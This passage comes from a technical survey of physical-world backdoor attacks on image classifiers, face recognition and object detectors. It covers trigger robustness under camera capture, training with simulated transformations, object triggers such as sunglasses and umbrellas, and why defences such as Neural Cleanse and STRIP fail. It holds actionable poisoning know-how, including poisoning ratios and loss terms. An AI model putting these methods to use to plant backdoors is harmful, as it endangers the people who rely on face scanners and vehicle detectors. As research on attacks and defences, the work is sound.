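pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 10 cm sticker spans 1,000 × 0.1 / 2 = 50 pixels at 2 metres and 10 pixels at 10 metres. Its area in the image falls from 2,500 pixels to 100. If the sticker has a chequered pattern of 8 by 8 squares, each square is about 6 pixels wide at the shorter distance and barely more than 1 at the longer one.

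A flat sticker looks narrower when viewed from the side. At 60 degrees from straight on, it looks about half as wide, and its far edge looks shorter than its near one. A hand, a hat or a branch may also cover part of the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme found that hiding the centre or the upper left of their square trigger reduced the ASR much more than hiding the same number of pixels at the edges or the lower right.

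The lens spreads each point of light over several pixels, which blurs away fine lines, and poor focus or movement makes the blur worse. The sensor adds random noise, especially in dim light. Noise can hide a faint trigger that covers a few pixels, but a large pattern is harder to hide because a network can combine evidence from thousands of pixels. The network can do this only if the pattern appears roughly where it learned to detect it, and a change of angle or distance moves the pattern.

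*Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes how a phone then processes the image. A filter over the sensor lets each pixel record only one of the three colours, so software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Software also corrects the white balance and removes false colours. These steps can smooth away or recolour a trigger that is only a pixel or two wide.

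The phone then usually saves the picture as a JPEG, which discards detail that people are unlikely to notice. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. To save space, JPEG divides each coefficient $c$ by a quantisation step $q$ and rounds to a whole number, so the decoded value is

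$$c' = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q)$$

Suppose the step is 16 and the trigger adds 5 to a coefficient that was 0. Then 5/16 is about 0.31, which rounds to 0, so compression removes the trigger from that coefficient. If the coefficient was 6, adding 5 makes it 11, and 11/16 rounds to 1. The decoded value is then 16, but without the trigger it would have been 0. A noise-like pattern that varies by about 5 levels per pixel typically adds about 5 to each of a block's 64 coefficients. So compression tends to erase faint triggers from smooth areas, where most coefficients are close to zero, and to distort them in textured ones.

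Last, the system shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts. Shrinking a video frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, for example, leaves the distant sticker about 3 pixels across. Each chequered square is then less than half a pixel wide, so black and white merge into grey.

Faint digital triggers usually fail on camera because they depend on small, exact differences between pixels, and ordinary capture changes the pixels more than the trigger does. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes a persistent trade-off in which better-hidden triggers are often more fragile. When Guo, Zhong and colleagues added simulated flips, rotations and colour changes, the ASR of Nguyen and Tran's warping attack was between 10% and 15% on four networks. Without the changes, it had been at least 97.9% on three of them. A model with no backdoor would score about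 10%. But the sample-specific triggers described earlier, which are also faint, kept an ASR of at least 99% under the same simulated changes. The test didn't include printing or photographing those triggers.

### Triggers that shift or change in appearance

A visible trigger can also fail when its position or brightness changes. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, using a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. When they moved the square by 2 or 3 pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. The square had always been in the same place during training, so the networks had not been trained to respond to it elsewhere. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the success rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

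In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in an object detector, a model that finds and labels each object in a picture. A patch trigger had an ASR of 85% at the position used in training, but only 4% averaged over positions across the image. They also trained a detector on a 50-pixel trigger, which had an ASR of 87% at that size. Shrinking the trigger to 10 pixels, the same fivefold reduction in apparent size as moving the sticker from 2 to 10 metres, cut the ASR to below 10%. Doubling it to 100 pixels cut the ASR to about 70%. They resized the trigger digitally, with no blur, noise or change of light, so the loss came from size alone.

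Pasquini and Böhme's face-recognition trigger was more tolerant. It was a larger square, blended into the photographs at up to 70% opacity, and changes too small for people to see never brought its ASR below 50%. Like Liu and colleagues, they found that shrinking the trigger did much more damage than enlarging it. When they shifted the trigger, the ASR peaked slightly at multiples of 8 pixels, possibly because JPEG compresses images in 8 by 8 blocks.

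In another test, eight volunteers held a printed copy of the trigger beside their faces in front of a webcam. The attack success rate was similar to that of a digital trigger in the same position, though the model's predictions were usually less confident. This is good evidence that a strong pattern can survive printing and a webcam at close range. But the volunteers lined the trigger up with a frame on the screen, which an attacker at a real door probably couldn't do.

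### Training on simulated views

Athalye and colleagues developed a general remedy, called expectation over transformation, for adversarial examples. Earlier attackers had optimised an image for one exact view, and it often stopped working when the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues instead choose a distribution $T$ of changes, such as rotations, lighting and noise, and look for an altered input $x'$ that works well on average:

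$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\left[\log P(t \mid \tau(x')) - \lambda\, d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\right]$$

Here $P(t \mid \tau(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns the changed input to the target class $t$, $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that difference. At each step, the algorithm draws random changes, estimates the average and adjusts $x'$ to raise it.

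They used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. An ordinary classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of its photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59. In simulation, their 3D objects had received the intended wrong label 83% of the time on average. Neither model had a backdoor, so these figures are not ASRs for backdoor triggers, but they show that training on simulated views can carry over to real photographs.

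A backdoor attacker can apply the same idea to the model's weights. The attacker keeps changing the poisoned samples during training, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger across many views:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|D^b|} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{|D^p|} L(f_\theta(\tau(\tilde{x}_i)), t)\right]$$

Li, Zhai and colleagues apply one random change to each poisoned image each time it comes up in training, because computing every variant would take too long. They printed a few triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on all the photographs and the one trained with random changes worked on all of them, but there were too few photographs to estimate a success rate.

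In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a face-recognition model on poisoned photographs. In each round, they applied random changes of distance, angle, rotation, brightness and noise to about half of these photographs. To test the attack, they took 20 photographs per setting of someone wearing a black square on the forehead. They repeated the attack with five target people.

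| Training | ASR in simple conditions | ASR in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Without simulated changes | 91% | 5% |
| With simulated changes | 99% | 78% |

Adding more poisoned samples did not make up for the lack of simulated changes in training. With 50 poisoned photographs, the ordinary backdoor worked every time in simple conditions but only 15% of the time in difficult ones, compared with 90% for the backdoor trained on simulated changes. The averages also obscure differences between target people, for whom the ASR in difficult conditions ranged from 65% to 90%.

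This remedy requires more control over training than many attackers have. Xue and colleagues apply new changes in every round, which someone who only contributes data can't do. A contributor could instead submit many versions of the trigger, but tests by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that this takes far more poisoned samples. Many honest trainers randomly crop and flip their training images to improve accuracy, which may help the attacker.

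Simulation also covers only the conditions its designers include. Xue and colleagues scaled their images by factors from 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to a 1.5-fold range of distances. Moving from 2 to 10 metres from the camera is a fivefold change. Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation but simulated only a narrow range of distances, and they say their method isn't guaranteed to work outside the distribution they chose. Covering a wider distribution generally requires a stronger, more visible alteration. Rotating a flat photograph also can't reproduce how a sticker curves around a forehead or catches the glare of a lamp.

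*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes using a trigger that scales with the object it is on and training on the most damaging simulated noise the researchers could find. Training on the worst case helps when a few conditions cause most of the failures, but it too depends on a simulation that includes those conditions.

### Changing the input as a defence

If a small shift can stop a trigger from working, a defender can make the shift deliberately. Li, Zhai and colleagues tested two ways to do this before an image is classified. One flips the image from left to right. The other shrinks it by 4 pixels and adds black padding around it at random, which changes the size and position of any trigger. Neither requires clean data, knowledge of the trigger or changes to the model, so both could work even with a model available only through an online service.

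The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for one of the paper's two networks. In the last column, the attacker had trained the backdoor on randomly flipped and shrunken images.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | Shrink and pad | Shrink and pad, against the prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 98.7% |
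| Label-consistent attack (Turner and colleagues) | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% | 90.9% |

Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it did not stop the label-consistent attack, whose trigger was symmetrical. It would also be a poor choice for road signs, because it would turn a left arrow into a right arrow. Shrinking and padding stopped all three ordinary attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

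The defence failed almost completely against the prepared attacker. The comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because the training used the same kinds of image change as the defence, and a defender could choose others. But the defender's options are limited, since the model must still recognise the changed image. Athalye and colleagues conclude, for much the same reason, that defences based on random input changes are not secure against adversarial examples.

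An attacker who wants a trigger to work at many angles and distances has to train the model to tolerate those changes. This training also helps the backdoor survive defences that transform the input image, so these defences are most useful against attackers who submit image files with a fixed trigger. *BATT* (2022) describes an attack whose trigger is itself a spatial transformation of the image. A defence that applied a similar transformation might activate the backdoor on an otherwise clean image.

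### Triggers made of light, by the camera or from sound

Some triggers are made with light, so there is no printed pattern for the camera to degrade. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, use an LED lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many phone cameras read their sensors one line at a time, so some lines record the lamp while it is on and others while it is off. This produces coloured stripes in the picture that people in the room cannot see. The attacker arranges for the victim to register their face under this light, so the stripes enter the system under the victim's correct name. The attacker later stands under similar light to impersonate the victim.

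The attack succeeded up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% of the time in physical tests that allowed three attempts. If the attempts were independent, that 40% would mean a success rate of about 16% per attempt. The gap is further evidence that simulation can overstate how well a trigger works. The study also includes systems that compare a new face with a stored picture without retraining the model. Their weakness is in the stored picture, so they don't contain a backdoor in the sense of a hidden rule learned by a model.

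The conditions that distort a trigger depend on the sensor. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) uses temperature as a trigger for detectors that sense heat instead of visible light, so darkness matters little but the object's material and temperature matter a lot. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) uses a flashing torch or laser pointer aimed at an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The torch's beam spread out and weakened with distance, while the laser's narrow beam produced the same trigger from every position the researchers tried.

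Guo, Zhong and colleagues used the camera itself as the trigger. Differences in lenses, sensors and image software leave slight traces, a "camera fingerprint", in every photograph. The researchers photographed ten kinds of object with ten models of phone and gave all the training photographs from one phone the target label, without changing any pixels. Ordinary networks were not sensitive enough to the fingerprint to learn the rule, so the researchers first trained a specialised network and then trained an ordinary one to imitate it. The final attack success rate was between 91% and 99.8% on four kinds of network, and at least 94.9% on photographs of objects from outside the ten categories.

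The definition of trigger robustness still fits this attack, but different conditions matter. The processing steps that damage a sticker help create this trigger, which isn't in the scene, so distance and angle should matter less. Changes to the file after the phone saves it could matter more. Guo, Zhong and colleagues don't report how the ASR changes when a messaging app shrinks and recompresses the photographs. They also used only one phone of each model, so the experiment can't show whether the network learned to recognise that particular phone or its whole product line. If it learned the product line, everyone who owned the same model would set off the backdoor by accident. The attack is useful only where people submit photographs from their own phones, since an attacker can't usually replace the camera in a car or a door.

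Playing a sound trigger through the air distorts it in similar ways. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies poorly, the room adds echoes, and other noises cover the quieter parts. For speech recognition, a microphone's electronics commonly measure the sound 16,000 times per second. At that rate, a recording can represent only frequencies below 8,000 hertz, so a higher-pitched trigger never properly reaches the model. A faint trigger that works in an audio file can therefore disappear when someone plays the file aloud. The trigger may also start at any point in the recording, just as a sticker's position can change in an image. An attacker who controls training can add simulated echoes, noise and delays to the poisoned recordings, but a real room may still differ from the simulated ones.

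## Experiments with real objects as triggers

Everyday objects are easy to use as triggers in front of a camera. A scarf, for example, attracts little attention and is large enough to remain visible after blur and compression that would erase a faint pattern. Before 2020, though, the evidence that such objects work as triggers came from small sets of photographs, such as Gu and colleagues' set showing a single stop sign with a Post-it note.

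### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested physical objects as backdoor triggers in face recognition. They used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a piece of white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings or one of two temporary face tattoos.

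The attacker in this study can add mislabelled photographs to the training set but doesn't control training or know the network. The researchers took three trained face-recognition networks, replaced the last layer of each and fine-tuned the last two on the volunteers' photographs. Each volunteer served as the target in turn. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), then the clean accuracy, at a poisoning ratio of 25%.

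| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

Every object had an ASR of at least 94% on every network, except for earrings, and white tape on DenseNet. Networks without a backdoor identified about 10% of the photographs with a trigger as the target, presumably because a tenth of them showed the target person. The dots lowered clean accuracy on two networks from at least 99% to 90%, and employees would soon complain about a door that misidentified one in ten of them. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for sunglasses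 but not for the dots.

The attack needed a poisoning ratio of 15 to 25%, much higher than most of the digital attacks described so far needed. This was still a modest number of photographs, about 76 to 143 added to about 428 clean ones. But at the 25% ratio, all 143 went under one person's name, alongside about 43 genuine photographs. Most of the pictures under that name would therefore show somebody else, and a colleague checking the folder would almost certainly notice.

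The researchers also reduced the share of poisoned photographs in the dataset by adding photographs of 65 public figures to those of their volunteers. The target was a public figure, and a quarter of the volunteers' photographs still carried the trigger. The attack success rate was between 97% and 100% for sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos, 85% for dots and 68% for tape. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, the rate for sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

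Everyone who wore a trigger in these tests was a volunteer whose face the network had learned in training, so the results don't cover an attacker whose face wasn't in the training data. The study also doesn't break down its results by distance or viewing angle.

### Why earrings failed

Adding more poisoned photographs did little to make earrings an effective trigger. At a poisoning ratio of 40%, the attack success rate on VGG16 was only 80%, and clean accuracy had dropped to 75%. The tattoos were about as small, so size doesn't explain the failure. Wenger and colleagues used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Those parts were in the face, even for a network with the earring backdoor.

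They then digitally moved the objects and trained new networks. On VGG16, earrings pasted in the middle of the face had an attack success rate of 99%. When sunglasses and a bandana were moved down to the neck, their success rates fell to 81% and 72%. The researchers conclude that a trigger for face recognition has to be on the face.

Their results for the other networks complicate this conclusion. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck had an ASR of 100%, higher than the 95% for sunglasses on the face, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. With a bandana, it fell from 94% to 64%. The network tended to misidentify clean faces as the target person. Wenger and colleagues suggest that a network unable to use the trigger learns some facial features from the poisoned photographs instead. Such a network identifies many people as the target whether or not they wear the object, so a high ASR isn't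 evidence that the trigger works.

This may be partly because the researchers fine-tuned only the last two layers of the networks. The earlier layers, which stayed unchanged, had learned to recognise faces, perhaps by discarding whatever surrounds them. A network trained from scratch might learn to recognise an earring as a trigger more easily, although a few thousand photographs would be too few to train one well.

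### Image quality and pasted objects

The researchers also digitally blurred and compressed the test photographs and added random noise. The ASR for sunglasses and the bandana stayed high even when the damage visibly lowered clean accuracy. With smaller objects, ASR and clean accuracy mostly fell together. Images too poor to show a worn object are often too poor to identify the person, whereas a faint digital trigger can be lost while the face is still recognizable. In a separate test, Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers in a new setting with another phone, and the bandana had an ASR of 95% on faces taken from the video.

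Photographing the right people wearing a trigger object takes an attacker a lot of work, so the researchers cut sunglasses and a bandana out of photographs, pasted them onto clean faces and trained on the results. When volunteers wore the real objects, the attack success rate closely followed the rate for pasted ones. A pasted object can evidently replace a real one in training, at least when it covers much of a face.

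### Why four defences did poorly

Wenger and colleagues tried four defences on the networks with the six successful triggers, again at a poisoning ratio of 25%.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches a finished model for a small change that sends any input to one class | Flagged 60% of models with dots, 30% with tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with tattoos or a bandana |
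| Spectral signatures | Looks for outlying latent representations | Caught 41–45% of poisoned photographs |
| Activation clustering | Splits each class into two groups | Caught 41–54% of poisoned photographs, with a false-positive rate of 58–74% |
| STRIP | Blends each input with clean images and flags it if the answer hardly changes | Caught 11–41% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5% |

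When the researchers removed the photographs that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. They attribute this to the defense's assumption that poisoned and clean inputs activate different neurons. On VGG16, the correlation between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86, depending on the object and the layer. They argue that a network already represents real objects such as sunglasses, so a photograph containing them doesn't stand out the way an artificial pattern does.

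The high poisoning ratio is another possible explanation for two of the failures. Spectral signatures and activation clustering work best when poisoned samples are a minority of their class, but here they made up about 77% of the target class. That made the clean photographs the unusual ones, which could explain why activation clustering flagged them more often than the poisoned ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of real objects from that of so many poisoned photographs. It is better evidence against Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which don't examine the training data.

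### Objects that a dataset already contains

Public image collections may already contain the photographs an attacker needs. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, point out that many pictures show more than one object. If a collection has enough pictures of guitars, horses and umbrellas that also show jeans, an attacker can make jeans the trigger by relabelling those pictures as the target class, without taking new photographs or pasting jeans into existing ones.

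To find suitable triggers, the method represents the image collection as a graph. Each object is a point, and a line joins two objects that appear in the same pictures, weighted by the number of those pictures. An object with many heavily weighted lines can serve as a trigger for many classes. The method then selects classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another. Otherwise, if the trigger is jeans, the model might learn to associate a guitar with the target class instead.

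The researchers applied the method to ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection. They kept only triggers that appeared in at least five classes, with at least 50 pictures in each. The most central triggers in Open Images were wheels, jeans and chairs. With about ten classes and a poisoning ratio of 20%, these triggers had an average attack success rate of 68%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for a model without a backdoor. It fell to 58% when the researchers skipped the step that keeps overlapping classes apart.

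An inspector searching for altered pictures would find none in such a dataset. But the pictures still have wrong labels, so the attacker must control the labelling. The attack is much weaker than the one with sunglasses, possibly because jeans vary more from picture to picture than a single pair of sunglasses does. Since the test pictures came from the same collections, the trigger did not have to work in front of a particular camera.

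The four defences again did badly. Spectral signatures caught 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing those pictures and retraining lowered the ASR by only 4%. With ten classes of equal size and a poisoning ratio of 20%, about 71% of the target class is poisoned, so this experiment has the same weakness as the one on faces.

### Distance, angle and position in object detection

A face scanner usually receives one face in the middle of the picture. An object detector searches a whole scene and draws a box around each object, so a trigger may appear anywhere in the picture and at almost any size. The attacker may want the detector to mislabel an object, miss it or report objects that aren't there.

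Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, planted backdoors that disable a detector. Their attacker controls training, leaves all labels correct and adds a second loss that is low when the detector fails on triggered images. One version floods the output with false objects, and the other makes the detector treat everything as background. The researchers measured the damage by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects, labelling them correctly and placing boxes accurately around them. On a collection of everyday scenes, a digital trigger reduced one detector's score from 35.8 to 0.4 with the first version and from 36.0 to 6.6 with the second. Flooding the output also made the detector take roughly seven to ten times as long to process each image, which could be dangerous in a car.

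They then put the triggers in front of a camera, at distances from 1 to 5 metres and angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Four of the five triggers were fixed patterns, including a chessboard and a picture of a basketball, and the fifth was a real basketball. They prepared the detector for the real ball by using an image generator to add slightly different basketballs to the training pictures. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded in each of five distance zones.

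| Trigger | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Zone 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 54 | 83 | 32 | 5 | 0 |
| Picture of a basketball | 54 | 90 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Real basketball | 54 | 96 | 98 | 87 | 41 |

The real ball also worked better from the side, succeeding in 58% and 60% of frames at the two most extreme angles, compared with 17% and 15% for the chessboard. But it was no better than the patterns in the first distance zone. If that zone is the closest to the camera, the result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a trigger also becomes less effective when it appears larger than it did in training.

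Zhang and colleagues credit the varied training pictures for the improvement, but the real ball's shape may also have helped. A sphere has the same outline from every side, while a flat picture narrows as the camera moves around it. Testing a real ball on a detector that had learned only one fixed picture would separate the two effects. The rates are also less precise than they look, because each comes from 100 consecutive frames that closely resemble one another. A single set of 100 frames can't produce reported values such as 14.68%, so the rates are presumably averages over several runs. The study doesn't show how much effect was lost between the digital and camera tests, since the first measured average precision and the second counted successful frames.

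In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues measure trigger robustness when only the trigger's position varies. They average the attack success rate (ASR) over many positions in a picture and call this the trigger radiating effect. In one test, training with a patch in a single place gave an average of 5.9%. Alternating between two places raised the average to between 17% and 47%, depending on the places, but the trigger still rarely worked far from both.

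The full attack therefore uses many positions. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several sides and inserted the photographs into training images at random sizes and positions. They report a trigger radiating effect 70.81% better than in earlier attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. The attacker needs full control of training and poisons 30% of the images to make objects change label, or 70% to make them disappear. The scans with one and two training positions used a digital patch, so they isolate the effect of position but omit lighting, blur and other effects of using a camera.

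### From digital tests to real cameras

Testing the same attack with digital and real triggers can show how much the attack success rate (ASR) drops when the trigger is a real object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with traffic signs in *BadDet+*. They trained four detectors on road scenes after digitally adding a blue square to some of the signs. They then tested the detectors on new scenes with digital squares and on another team's photographs of signs with real squares.

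| Detector | Sign disappears: digital | Real | Sign mislabelled: digital | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 96.4% | 85.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 92.0% | 67.7% |

The ASR fell by 8 to 34 percentage points. The trigger may not account for the whole drop, because the two sets of pictures also show different signs in different places. In one test of an older attack on Faster R-CNN, the ASR was higher with real squares (97.8%) than with digital ones (94.0%). Adding digital squares to photographs of the same physical signs would make a cleaner comparison.

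Wenger and colleagues found no such gap with sunglasses and bandanas. Trigger size may explain the difference. Sunglasses cover a large part of a face, whereas the digital square was a tenth the length of the sign's shorter side and at most 24 pixels across.

Dunnett and colleagues also show that ASR can exaggerate an attack's effect on a detector. A detector may draw two boxes around the same stop sign and label one "stop" and the other "speed limit". ASR counts this as a success, even though the detector also gave the correct label. The researchers therefore report how often the detector still finds the original class. An earlier attack on everyday scenes had an ASR of 99.5% against FCOS, but FCOS still found the original object 76% of the time. With their own attack and real squares on signs, it still found the original sign in 44% of cases. Whether a car would then stop depends on how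 its software handles the conflicting boxes.

To suppress the correct answer, they add a penalty to the training loss. For each predicted box that closely overlaps a triggered object, the penalty is

$$-\log\left[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\right], \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $z$ is the detector's score for the object's true class and $\tau$ is a threshold. A score 4 above the threshold adds about 4 to the loss, while a score 4 below it adds only 0.02. Training therefore pushes the true class down until the detector either misses the object or gives it the attacker's label. This requires control of the training process, and half of the training images were poisoned.

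Dunnett and colleagues argue that data poisoning alone is unreliable for making objects disappear. In their tests, removing the training labels of signs with added digital squares made 94% of such signs disappear on DINO but only 4% on Faster R-CNN. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) had much more success in *CIS-BA* with a different kind of trigger. Their attacker changes only labels and has no influence over training or the images.

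*CIS-BA* uses the relative position of two objects as the trigger, in this case a person beneath an umbrella. A pair counts as a trigger if the top of the person's bounding box lies within the height of the umbrella's box and the left and right sides of the person's box lie within the umbrella box's width. Zhao and colleagues found 1,779 such images among 118,287 training pictures, a poisoning ratio of 1.5%. They either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's label, then fine-tuned two detectors.

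The researchers measured the ASR only on nine phone videos, which contained about 17,000 frames. Six videos varied the lighting, the angle (through a full turn) and the distance (from 1 to 17 metres), and the ASR averaged at least 98.8% for both attacks on both detectors. In the other three, where the umbrella moved and the researchers swapped in another person or umbrella, the averages were between 95.4% and 98.0%. The study had no matching digital test, so we can't tell from it whether the ASR drops from digital to physical conditions.

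The two studies don't necessarily conflict. An umbrella is large, and the detectors could already recognise it, so they only had to learn a new rule about familiar objects. A blue square a few pixels wide is much harder to learn. The videos also contain only a few people and umbrellas, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The disappearance results need a comparison with a clean detector, which might also miss someone 17 metres away or half hidden by an umbrella. This comparison matters less for the attack that turns a person into a stop sign, since a clean detector is unlikely to make that mistake.

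### Accidental activation

An ordinary object has one serious drawback as a trigger, which is that other people own it too. If a passer-by sets off the backdoor, the model's owner sees a strange error and may start looking for the cause. Suppose a share $p_k$ of ordinary inputs contains object $k$, and a share $f_k$ of those inputs activates the backdoor. If each input contains at most one such object, the false triggering rate is

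$$F = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

and the chance of at least one accident in $n$ independent inputs is $1-(1-F)^n$. If one visitor in a thousand wears a headband that works half the time, $F$ is 0.05%. There is then a 39% chance of an accident within 1,000 visits and a 99% chance within 10,000. The sum must also include innocent people wearing the trigger object itself, for whom $f_k$ is simply the ASR.

In their face-recognition study, Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, including hats, masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and measured how often each one set off a bandana or sunglasses backdoor. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among the worst. The VGG16 and ResNet50 models with the bandana backdoor still had 100% accuracy on clean test photographs, because those photographs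 contained too few similar objects to reveal the problem.

The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. The researchers traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs, from which the model learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target person. When the researchers removed those three people from the data and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. The precision of a backdoor can therefore depend on clean data that the attacker didn't supply or see.

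An attacker can supply some of that data. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas, which greatly reduced false triggering but didn't eliminate it. Wen and colleagues did the same for text by training on near-miss examples. These examples make the attack harder to discover by accident, but the attacker has to prepare more material and predict which look-alikes people will wear.

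Zhao and colleagues also tested near misses, using 3,199 frames in which the umbrella was in the wrong position relative to the person. The false triggering rate averaged between 0.5% and 3.9%, depending on the detector and the attack, and reached 11% in one video. Most of the errors came from frames that nearly satisfied the rule. These rates cover only frames that break the rule. A pedestrian holding an umbrella overhead in the rain satisfies it, so the backdoor would also make detectors miss ordinary people on rainy streets.

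A standard accuracy test might still miss the backdoor. If people under umbrellas are as common in the 5,000 validation pictures as in the training data, about 75 of the pictures would contain the trigger. Errors on so few pictures would barely change a score averaged over 80 classes, and the detectors' average precision fell by less than one point. A defender would be more likely to notice the backdoor by testing pictures of people under umbrellas separately.

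Wenger and colleagues' method of searching a public collection for triggers makes accidental activation more likely, because it favours objects that appear often and alongside many other things. They excluded triggers such as "human hand" to avoid accidents, but jeans and chairs are also common. Zhang and colleagues recommend a rare object, but their example is a basketball, and they report no tests with footballs or other round objects. Dunnett and colleagues tried green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, but trained a new backdoor for each. Their results show that other colours can serve as triggers, but don't show whether a backdoor trained on blue also responds to green.

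A good test would include objects that resemble the trigger to different degrees, such as other examples of the same object, objects with a similar shape or colour, and unrelated things worn or placed in the same position. The same people or scenes should appear with each object, and a clean model should classify the same pictures so that ordinary errors don't count as activations. The results should also be listed separately for each object. A 20% average over 26 accessories could mean that every accessory activates the backdoor occasionally or that five activate it every time, and the model's owner will quickly notice the problem if one of those five is a common hat.

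## Persistence in image models: fine-tuning, retraining and pruning

An attacker usually loses control of a backdoored model once someone else starts using it. The new owner may fine-tune it for another task, shrink it to run on a cheaper device or retrain it when more data arrive. How much of the attack success rate (ASR) remains depends on the change.

### What each change can remove

| Change | What the owner does | What it can do to a backdoor |
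|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layers | Retrains the last layers and leaves the others as they are | Changes how the model responds to the trigger's latent representation, but not the representation itself |
| Fine-tuning every layer | Continues training all the weights | Can overwrite the backdoor, though clean data contain no examples that correct it |
| Retraining on the same data | Starts again from random weights | Plants the backdoor again |
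| Retraining on cleaned data | Removes suspect samples, then starts from random weights | Removes the backdoor if too few poisoned samples remain to teach it |
| Pruning | Deletes neurons or weights | Removes the backdoor if it depends on the deleted parts |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to save memory | May disturb a weak backdoor by accident |
| Distillation | Trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs | Usually leaves the backdoor behind, unless the images used contain the trigger |

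Retraining from random weights discards everything the old model learned, so whether the backdoor returns depends on the data. If the poisoned samples are still there, the new model learns the backdoor again. Removing only some of them may not help, as Qi and colleagues found with their adaptive attacks. Removing all of them prevents the backdoor from returning, but someone who downloaded a finished model often doesn't have the original training data.

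Quantisation makes much smaller changes, rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. Engineers choose a spacing that barely changes the model's answers, so a backdoor that produces the attacker's label with high confidence should usually survive too.

Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an old one, can remove a backdoor or pass it on. If the training uses only clean images, the new network has little chance to learn how the old one responds to the trigger. In the camera-fingerprint attack, though, the images used for distillation contained the trigger, so the new network learned the backdoor too.

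### Why frozen layers preserve a backdoor

In transfer learning, a developer adapts a network trained for one task to another. The early layers of an image network detect general features such as edges and shapes, so developers often freeze them (leave their weights unchanged) and retrain only the later layers. This saves data and computing time. Freezing also preserves any neurons in those early layers that detect a trigger.

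Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting their backdoored network for US traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept the layers that extract features and retrained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. They repeated the test after strengthening the backdoor by multiplying the relevant weights by up to 100.

| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
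|---|---|---|
| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
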